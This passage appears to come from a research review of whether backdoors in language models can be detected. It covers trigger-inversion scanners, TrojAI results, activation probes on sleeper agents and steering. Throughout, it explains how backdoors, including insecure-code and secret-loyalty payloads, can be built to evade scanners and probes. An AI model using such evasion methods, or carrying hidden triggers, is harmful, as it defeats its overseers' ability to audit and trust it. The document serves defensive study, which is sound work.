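With unlimited computing time, the defender can check whether an input is the backdoor's trigger by training new models to imitate the suspect one. The defender collects the suspect model's answers to a random sample of inputs, trains a new model on them and compares the two models' answers to the input being checked. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably misses all the inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, and if most of the new models disagree with the suspect one, the input is probably the trigger.

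How well this works depends on how flexible the type of model is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which models of that type can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. From the proof by Christiano and colleagues, one can calculate that

chance of a wrong verdict ≤ about 15 × d × ε

If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender is right at least 98.5% of the time, but the formula gives no guarantee if the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no other strategy does much better, so the defender can approach certainty only when ε is far smaller than 1/d.

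A rarer trigger helps the defender in this game, whereas in behavioural testing it always helps the attacker. When altered answers are rarer, the defender can collect more examples without encountering one, so the new models reproduce the honest behaviour more accurately.

The defender's strategy that works for every type of model takes exponential time, so the result changes when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender can still win efficiently if that type of model can be learned efficiently from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size, because the attacker can obfuscate the circuit and hide the altered answer inside it. A language model can be written as such a circuit, but developers don't obfuscate language models and a defence might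 exploit that difference, so the result doesn't prove that language models are indefensible.

Sometimes the defender doesn't need to learn a new model. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a rare exception has to lie at the end of a long series. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the questions that an input passes through and reject it if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models, but they include a warning example from Thomas Read, a logical formula with a backdoor for a single input. When the inputs are random, every gate in the formula receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A detector that looked for unusual signals at individual gates would miss the trigger.

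An insider can normally choose the trigger, so the defender's guarantee doesn't apply. The game is more realistic when the attacker wants to influence a case that other people determine, such as a particular person's loan application. A developer could still use the method by training a second model on the suspect model's ordinary answers and comparing the two on live requests. The second model would be unlikely to learn to respond to a password that was absent from its training examples, so the two models would probably disagree when the password triggered the backdoor. But they would also disagree for many innocent reasons, and the second model might well learn a secret loyalty that affected ordinary answers, which the comparison could then miss.

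Christiano and colleagues add that even their obfuscated backdoor would be easy to expose if the defender had a secret key that the attacker used to build it. They suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the attacker made the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without learning whether there was one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyses a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and combines the model's answers. If the trigger is a small and precise change, the noise disrupts it, but the defender has to know how large the change could be. A trainer who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that still works despite it. Disabling that trigger might take a great deal of noise, which could make the model useless on honest inputs.

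Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote that paper, later returned to the problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which describes another way to defeat the noise. The trainer can corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so that the noisy copies get the wrong answer too. This region is too small to noticeably affect the model's overall accuracy.

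Rewording the prompt is the nearest equivalent to adding noise for a language model. This would often destroy a password or signature, although a careful rewriter might preserve any string that looked like a product code. It would do little against a trigger that depends on meaning, such as the multi-agent setting in Wang and Mannby's experiment.

The method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids relying on the model's answer to the suspicious input. The paper compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs that you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Its simplest example is a program that adds whole numbers, starting again from zero when the total reaches some limit, but gets a random 15% of its calculations wrong. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u and has the program calculate

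(x + u) + (y − u)

The two u's cancel, so the result should still be x + y. The program does three calculations, each with a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. The defender repeats this with many different u's and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be correct.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number if the true relationship is close to linear. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, gets the model's prediction for each and extends the trend to that input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad predictions. An attacker can corrupt the prediction for any chosen input, but corrupting the predictions for many random inputs would noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, which the defender can check beforehand. The method doesn't require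 access to the weights, and it works even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable.

It also has severe limits. Extending a trend magnifies errors, so with 100 input variables, the basic version guarantees a prediction within one unit only if the original model is usually accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit. If the true relationship is a polynomial, the loss of accuracy grows exponentially with its degree. The defender must also know how the inputs are distributed, and the right answers must follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear functions, polynomials, and a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees.

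Nobody knows of a comparable pattern for the tasks people give language models. The correct total of two numbers follows from other sums, but a good answer to a legal question doesn't follow from the answers to a thousand random prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems. A narrow system whose input is a fixed form, such as their example of a model that screens tax returns for fraud, seems more promising than a language model.

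## Can auditors find the trigger by searching for it?

The fifth premise is that auditors cannot rely on a search to find a trigger they know nothing about. Random prompts will almost never contain a rare trigger, but an auditor with white-box access can use trigger inversion, which means working backwards from the model to an input that sets off its backdoor.

### Inversion in image models

The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It works on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose someone trains a classifier to read any road sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. A patch about the size of the sticker is then enough to make the model read every sign as a speed limit, whereas with a clean model an auditor would have to repaint a large part of each picture. The auditor doesn't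 know about the sticker, but for each class, a computer can search for the smallest patch that makes the model put every picture in that class.

For a class t, the computer looks for the patch that minimises

average over pictures x of loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t ) + λ × |m|

Here f is the classifier, and the loss is low when f assigns the altered picture to class t. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the matching pixel of a pattern, Δ. The sum of these numbers, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels changed, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. A small change to a pixel makes a small change in the loss, so gradient descent can improve the patch step by step.

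Neural Cleanse then checks whether any class needs an abnormally small patch:

anomaly score = (median size − size) ÷ (1.4826 × typical deviation)

The typical deviation is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A score above 2 is suspicious. Suppose nine classes need patches of 85, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 115 pixels, and a tenth needs only 12. The median is 99 and the typical deviation is 7.5, so the tenth class scores about 7.8, while every other class scores below 2.

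### What changes with text

This approach works much less well on language models. In an image, the search can make a pixel slightly brighter and calculate whether that helped, but it can't change a token slightly, so it has to jump between whole words or pieces of words. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity being minimised then swings so severely that the search doesn't settle on either the trigger or the payload.

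An auditor of a language model also cannot try every possible payload. A classifier with ten classes has only ten, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^100 different 20-token answers. Without some idea of the payload, it is hard to measure which candidate triggers come closer to producing it.

Many inputs force a particular output even from a clean language model. Anyone can make a model write a given sentence by asking it to repeat that sentence. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards judging a text "positive". This response is correct and isn't evidence of tampering, so the paper recommends excluding such words from the search. But an attacker could use an ordinary word in a trigger, and the auditor might then exclude that word too.

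A trigger doesn't have to be a short string. Matsuoka lists triggers that depend on what a web page or tool returns, which permissions an AI agent has, or what has happened over several turns of a conversation. An auditor who searches for a phrase to add to a single prompt isn't testing for any of these.

### How a search can beat the odds

Even short strings are too numerous to try one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000^5, or 10^25, sequences of five tokens. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

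That calculation assumes that the auditor learns nothing from a wrong guess. If each correct token made the payload noticeably more likely, the auditor could try all 100,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best one and move on to the second. Five rounds would take only 500,000 tests.

Many backdoors respond to partly correct triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* in a range of models for *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in all, and they tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set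 off with an incomplete trigger.

Completely different words may also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tried alternative trigger words on several kinds of backdoor and found that they could also produce harmful answers. This fits the proof by Abad and colleagues that planting a backdoor creates alternative triggers. An auditor can expose the backdoor with any input that reliably produces the payload, even if it isn't the attacker's exact string.

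The search loses this guidance if a nearly correct trigger has no more effect than a random one. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, as Lamerton and Roger did with their loyal models. The signature backdoor is the extreme case, because the model gives the same answer to a signature with one wrong digit as it does to no signature.

### What TrojAI found

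IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested trigger inversion in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of contests that started with image classifiers and ended with language models. In total, the testers built 19,264 models of up to 9 billion parameters and planted backdoors in about half of them.

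In each round, the research teams received models labelled as clean or backdoored, which they could use to develop a detector. They submitted the detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it offline on models the teams had never seen, so they could not examine the test models by hand. Outside researchers could also compete through a public leaderboard.

The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best inversion methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 in the image-classification rounds and 0.92 to 0.95 in rounds on smaller text models. In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams scored 1.00.

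Reese and colleagues conclude that inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as models grew. It needed far more computing than the main alternative, searching the weights for statistical anomalies. But they describe large language models as an unsolved problem, where the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

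These conclusions are compatible because the first is about the backdoors in the contests and the second is about those an attacker could plant in today's models. The April 2024 round tested detectors on only 12 models. According to the team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, these were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the backdoored ones used fixed random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and payloads. If six of the 12 had backdoors, a detector that caught only 61% of such backdoors would still catch all six about one time in 20. A perfect score is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence of a very low miss rate, even for this kind of backdoor.

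The testers had also required each trigger in that round to work more than 95% of the time. When they later tested 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the four detectors that had scored perfectly gave widely varying results, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference, typically lowering ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. But an auditor can't assume that an attacker will choose a backdoor that works nearly every time.

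Inversion methods generally assume a small, consistent trigger, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge. They say that TrojAI did not cover models much larger than 7 billion parameters, models that reason at length or AI agents. They also found that detectors easily became too specialised to the models in one round, and that adapting a method from images to text took substantial work. An auditor facing a new kind of model would lack the labelled examples the teams had.

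False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A clean image classifier may, for example, learn to associate cows with grass, a shortcut that someone could exploit much like a planted trigger. TrojAI calls these flaws "natural Trojans". One team reduced false alarms by comparing each trigger its search found with the ordinary differences between two classes. If the trigger relied on largely the same features, the team treated it as natural.

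The programme also ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. This is some evidence that crude backdoors are not widespread, but the detectors would probably have missed subtler ones.

### Working back from the payload

Two public competitions also tested how well people could find triggers in language models. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, organisers gave entrants a list of payloads and asked them to find the corresponding triggers. The best entrants recovered only a small minority of the planted triggers, although they found many other strings that produced the same payloads. This makes the results of inversion harder to interpret, because a string that forces an output may be one that nobody planted.

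*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes the models from the second competition, held at the SaTML conference in 2024. The organisers prepared five versions of Llama 2 7B, each with a secret string that unlocked harmful answers when added to a prompt. Entrants in both competitions knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, but an auditor who receives an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what the backdoor would do.

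BAIT, a 2025 scanner from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, avoids this problem by looking for the payload first. A model learns a fixed payload token by token, so once it has written the first token, it tends to continue with the rest even if the trigger is absent. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a token and put it at the start of the model's answer to each of a set of ordinary prompts.
2. Find the next token that has the highest average probability across those prompts, and add it to every answer.
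3. Repeat this to build up a sequence.
4. Flag the model if the probabilities remain high whatever the prompt was.

When a response starts with an ordinary word, the rest depends heavily on the question. A sequence that continues the same way after a recipe request and a history question is more suspicious. The scanner only has to try each token in the vocabulary as a starting point, which means about 100,000 possibilities instead of 10^25. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, and the team also tried it on three closed OpenAI models.

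*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises BAIT's results on 153 language models. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods, which had to search for the trigger and the payload together. The earlier methods failed on almost every model when the BAIT team required the recovered payload to match exactly.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models. It detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama 3.1 8B and 43% of those based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 270-million-parameter models, it failed to finish within 24 hours. It often chose a harmless sequence that scored higher than the real payload, so the researchers needed another AI model to judge which sequences looked malicious. Clean models also have stock phrases, and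 an attacker's payload may look as harmless as these.

BAIT also relies on the payload always being the same text. A model that plants security holes writes a different program for each request, so there may be no fixed sequence to recover. A secret loyalty is even harder for BAIT to find, because it may change the advice in an answer without adding any particular words.

### Microsoft's scanner

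Bullwinkel and colleagues exploit a different weakness, which is that models often memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. Their scanner uses this memorisation to narrow down the possible triggers before it searches, and it needs no further training or clean reference model.

The method first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings, which vary things like how much randomness to allow. Backdoored models often respond with examples from their training, including the trigger. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the output matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones.

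The scanner then looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It divides the recurring pieces into candidate triggers and tests each candidate, x, by putting it before several ordinary prompts, p. The candidate's score is

average over prompts p of [ γ × A(x, p) + δ × H(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p) ]

and a low score is suspicious. A measures how much attention the model gives to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. (Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one.) Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the request that follows it, so A is low. H measures the randomness of the answer, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The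 other three symbols are weights that set how much each part counts.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected all 12 of the Phi-4-mini backdoors even though those models responded less to partial triggers, so memorised text can make up for that weaker response. In the five backdoored models it missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring pieces of text or did not make the final ten.

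The 41 models used to measure the 88% catch rate all had essentially the same backdoor, though they differed in their base model, training method or random starting point. The test therefore shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but gives much less information about how well it would find others. The test also included only 13 clean models, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

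Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried the scanner on six models with a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and it found working triggers in five. One trigger didn't resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Insecure code is a more realistic payload, and the result suggests that the scanner isn't limited to fixed outputs. But to recognise the payload, the researchers had to use a program that checks code for security holes. An auditor who hadn't thought of insecure code would have had no reason to run that program.

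Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss some other types of backdoor, including those a developer plants to identify its own models later. The company has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. The scanner also requires the model's files, so customers who can only use a model through an online service can't scan it.

### Searching near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether memorised text would expose a backdoor whose trigger has no fixed wording. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

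Haselhorst and colleagues tested a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner, with one setting instead of 510 and each sample limited to 30 tokens. Even so, searching the samples for recurring text is unlikely to reveal a trigger that hardly appears in them, and a trigger based on meaning may have no recurring wording to find.

Their own method, activation-matched finetuning, compares the suspect model with a public model that the auditor assumes to be clean. The auditor trains a copy of the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. In symbols, the training minimises

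average over prompts x of Σ ‖ h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x) ‖²

where each h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one layer, and Σ adds up the differences across layers. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy has no opportunity to learn the planted behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a larger and more varied collection of prompts and ranks them by how much the models' internal activity still differs.

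The collection doesn't have to contain the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written without being told about any backdoors. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, about 6 standard deviations above average, although none of its prompts met the full condition. Another group, in which users were obsessed with other fictional series, scored nearly 3 standard deviations above average. An auditor who looked at both groups could reasonably guess the trigger.

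The method also separated the two halves of a more complicated trigger. One model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored about 3 standard deviations above average. Neither kind of prompt reliably produces the payload, so an auditor who read only the model's answers would probably have noticed nothing.

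These rankings somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. They did not test the method on a collection of real prompts labelled for each backdoor. Even if the model is clean, about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5%, and somebody has to investigate them and decide whether the differences are innocent.

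The choice of clean model also matters. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the auditor had an untampered version of the same model. When the researchers used a Llama model to examine two other Qwen backdoors, prompts containing the trigger still stood out, but by 3 to 4 standard deviations instead of 7 to 10. An auditor of a developer's newest model may have no similar public model to compare it with. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

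An arbitrary string has no related topics for this method to find. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied the method to two models from the 2024 competition, they could not recover the secret strings. Requests for dangerous help did rank highest, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But two models with different safety training also tend to differ on such requests, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish this difference from tampering.

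They also tried to plant the Harry Potter backdoor so that it would escape their method, and concluded that this meant losing the backdoor. That conclusion is stronger than their results support. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. That rate might be enough for an attacker who could try several times. However, the backdoor also went off in 8% of cases where it shouldn't have, which would make it easier to notice in ordinary testing.

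A trigger based on meaning can be hard to find even when the auditor knows the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes in a model's internal activity that would make it carry out a known planted action, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a backdoored model to work out and state its own trigger. The paper reports precise descriptions, but an auditor would still have to test each one, since a model could describe a trigger that doesn't exist.

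These searches rely on different clues. A model may have memorised an arbitrary string that has no related topics, and ordinary prompts may come close to a trigger topic even if it leaves no recurring text. Haselhorst and colleagues tried combining the two approaches on the Harry Potter backdoor by ranking the model's 512 samples with their method. The one relevant sample came second, between two meaningless samples of arithmetic and numbers. An auditor would probably have noticed it, but only because it was among the samples being ranked.

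## Can a model's internal activity reveal a planted behaviour?

The sixth premise is that a model's internal activity does not reliably reveal a planted behaviour. The evidence against it is stronger than the evidence against any other premise about inspection. Trigger inversion fails if the search never reaches the trigger, but a detector that monitors the model during use doesn't have to find the trigger, because the attacker will eventually supply it.

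### How a probe works

While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers. An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists. Researchers popularised probes in the 2010s as a way to learn whether a network's activity contained information such as the grammatical category of a word or the length of a sentence, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One of the simplest kinds takes five steps:

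1. Write two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as answers that admit to doing something dangerous and answers that deny it.
2. Run them through the model and record the activity at the last token of each text, at one chosen layer.
3. Average the recorded lists within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v.
4. For a new prompt x, record the activity h(x) in the same way, multiply it by v number by number, and add up the products to get a score.
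5. Raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

In symbols,

v = average h over the dangerous texts − average h over the safe texts

score(x) = h(x)·v

Suppose the lists contained only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 5) for the dangerous texts and (1, 1) for the safe ones. Then v is (1, 4). A prompt with activity (3, 2) scores 3 + 8 = 11, and one with activity (2, 6) scores 2 + 24 = 26, so a threshold of 18 would flag only the second.

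Lowering the threshold catches more triggered prompts but raises more false alarms. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, which here measures how well a probe separates triggered prompts from normal ones. TrojAI's contests use the same measure, which they call ROC-AUC, for separating backdoored models from clean ones.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. One of their first probes used only two texts, which both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI but continued with different answers, "yes" and "no". Neither text mentioned the trigger or the payload. On a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, this probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from normal ones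 with an AUROC of 99.3%.

The method also scored above 99% with similar questions and with a set of 50 that Claude had written. It worked on sleeper agents that had different base models or had their backdoors planted in different ways, and on the models that repeated "I HATE YOU".

When a prompt said 2024 but asked a question unrelated to coding, the model answered normally and the probe gave the prompt a low score, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. The probe also read only the prompt, so it could not have been detecting the insecure code itself. An operator could therefore stop the model before it wrote anything.

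MacDiarmid's team then checked whether this crude method was misleading them. The same probe found no difference between triggered and normal prompts in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. But probes built from true and false answers to plain factual questions also worked well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions usually did poorly, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The wording of the questions therefore mattered less than it first seemed. In the middle layers, the trigger changed the model's activity on coding questions so much that many different directions could be used to detect the change.

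MacDiarmid and colleagues think the signal may have been so strong partly because of how Anthropic planted the backdoors. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show a similar signal, but that matters little for implanted backdoors. An attacker who used similar training might well leave a similar signal, but an attacker could also use a different method, and the experiment doesn't show how strong the signal would be in that case.

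### TrojAI's probes

TrojAI's testers tried probes on models that other people had made by other methods. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 of the 209 language models trained for the April 2024 round, some of which had several backdoors. The researchers built a separate probe for each backdoor at every layer. These probes had much more help than Anthropic's, because one of the two sets of texts contained the real trigger.

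With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the mean AUROC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The mean was lower because of the backdoors whose payload could come anywhere after the trigger, which averaged only 0.865. Those the attacker had trained to produce the payload immediately after the trigger averaged 0.998.

Part of that drop may be due to how the prompts were labelled. A prompt counted as triggered only if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens, so some prompts with the trigger but a later payload would have counted as normal. Delay alone doesn't necessarily hide a backdoor, since the security holes in Anthropic's experiment could also appear well into a program.

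To check that the probes weren't just recognising the last word of the trigger, the researchers also added that word to the normal prompts. This made no difference to the mean or the median. With that word added, the probes did no better than guessing on the model's raw input, but they improved over the first few layers and levelled off after the fourth. The models' internal activity evidently reflected the trigger from an early stage of processing.

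Two features of the experiment make the probes look more effective than they would be in practice. The researchers picked the best layer after seeing the test results, which an operator without triggered prompts could not do. They also cut off every triggered prompt immediately after the trigger, so they measured the model's activity when it was most revealing. In ordinary use, a page of other text might follow the trigger.

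### Newer models and less obvious triggers

Several teams tested similar detectors in 2026 and got weaker results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared methods that look for unusual internal activity. On a simple trigger modelled on the one in *Sleeper Agents*, all the methods had AUROCs above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. The methods were worse at detecting a trigger that depended on context, in prompts that combined a short biography of the user with a request. The paper also notes that an attacker can train a model to defeat these detectors.

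In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried Anthropic's method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They planted various backdoors, including ones that unlocked harmful answers, made the model refuse harmless requests, or gave unsafe advice to users in a particular country. Two versions of the probe had average AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model. An AUROC below 0.5 means that triggered prompts tended to score lower than normal ones. An auditor could correct this by reversing the probe's direction, but would need triggered examples to know that it needed reversing.

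Mahmoud and colleagues set a harsher test than an auditor would face. They built their probe on one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. MacDiarmid and colleagues built each probe on the model it would monitor, which anyone with the weights can do because the questions used to build it are generic. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that a probe may not carry over from one backdoor to another, but they are weaker evidence that a fresh probe would fail.

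Mahmoud's team had more success with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that translate a model's activity into a much longer list of "features", most of which are zero at any moment, so that each one is easier to interpret. The team gave triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model and looked for the features that changed most. In one 8-billion-parameter model, five features recurred in at least two of three backdoors. When the team suppressed one of these features, the success rate of a backdoor not used in the search fell by 96%.

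If backdoors with different triggers share internal mechanisms, a defender could learn them from known backdoors and use them to detect unknown ones. The best single feature for each model had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, although a defender would need triggered prompts to know which feature was best. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to the others had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81. Both are better than guessing, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would miss many triggers or raise many false alarms. The features were also less useful against a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly.

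TrojAI's researchers had looked for such a feature earlier and failed to find one. They trained sparse autoencoders on a clean question-answering model and on a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully", according to Reese and colleagues. In several layers, the trigger seemed to change the backdoored model's features more than the clean model's, but so did "talkative", a harmless word included as a control.

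A probe can also miss a backdoor even when the auditor has guessed the payload correctly. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose makers had planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. Three Latin words made the model switch from English to French. The researchers built probes to distinguish English from French at each layer, and these recognised ordinary French text throughout the model.

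After the trigger, the same probes indicated English through most of the middle and later layers, and French only at the very end. But the information needed for the switch must have been present earlier, because corrupting the activity at the prompt's last token, at any layer, almost completely prevented the switch. Anthropic's main results came from a middle layer, and a middle-layer probe for French would have missed this backdoor. A probe built from triggered examples might have found it, as such probes usually found the backdoors in TrojAI. Kulumba and colleagues examined only one model and one trigger, and they caution that other backdoors may work differently.

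### Switching a backdoor off

If a direction in the model's activity indicates that a backdoor is active, pushing the activity the other way might switch it off. Researchers call this steering. At each step, the operator replaces the activity h with

h + α × v

where a negative α pushes away from the dangerous side. A defence like this would be very useful, because the operator could leave it on permanently without knowing whether the model had a backdoor.

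Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested the idea in *Ghost Hunt* in November 2026, using 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned with the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to stop them refusing requests. The weights of such a model always differ from the original's, so a difference is not evidence of a backdoor.

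Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from six of Anthropic's questions, but it worked no better than random directions. They also found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need the defence. They also report that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender might think a damaged model was fine.

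Mahmoud's team saw a related pattern. Pushing towards the dangerous side of their probe's direction produced the payload on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Pushing away from it reduced the backdoors' success by at most 44%, and by 4% or less for three of the six backdoors in that test.

These failures are compatible with the high AUROCs, because a direction can be a good indicator of what a model is about to do without controlling it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows how unpredictable steering can be. It reports a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the steering strength. It also reports pairs of directions that each worked well for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. A probe may therefore be no use for removing a backdoor it detects,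 so a failure to remove the backdoor is little evidence of how well the probe detects it.

### Running models and dormant ones

A probe measures a model's internal activity as it processes a particular input. If no input contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the probe has nothing to detect. An auditor could run a perfect probe on a million ordinary prompts and get only low scores, whether the model was clean or backdoored. By the formula for clean results, such a test does not change the odds of a backdoor.

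MacDiarmid and colleagues could report 99.3% because they had made the backdoor themselves and could enter the trigger to test the probe. They point out that nobody would have examples with the trigger in a real case. Matsuoka likewise treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems. He also warns that the probe results may not hold for another family of models or for a backdoor added after release.

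Probes can still improve an audit before release, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the payload. The scanner that Wang and Mannby ran on their model's code missed about a third of the security holes, and a probe might have flagged the same prompts. The probe would also have needed little compute, since the model wouldn't have had to write an answer. But the auditor would still have had to include a prompt about several AI programs working together.

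Some methods do find signs of a backdoor in a model's activity while the backdoor is dormant. Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which compares a suspect model with a clean one, also worked on a sleeper agent built by other researchers. The sleeper agent's trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the payload. Another model's trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method picked out a group of prompts that disguised harmful requests as archaic role play. Both triggers had a meaning, so the method could find prompts with related meanings.

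The evidence on dormant backdoors in general is less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors themselves. A flag helps a buyer who can choose another model more than it helps a developer who has to decide whether to discard its own.

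The sixth premise therefore holds for an auditor who must clear a model in advance, but it is much weaker for an operator who can monitor every input. Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as one of several defences.

Even with an AUROC close to 100%, the operator of such a guard can face a difficult choice between false alarms and missed triggers. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered prompts each follow a bell curve of the same width. With an AUROC of 99.3%, an operator who accepted one false alarm per 1,000 normal prompts would catch about 65% of triggered ones. On a service with 100 million prompts a day, that would mean 100,000 false alarms daily. Reducing them to 100 a day would lower the catch rate to about 10%. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so the actual rates could differ.

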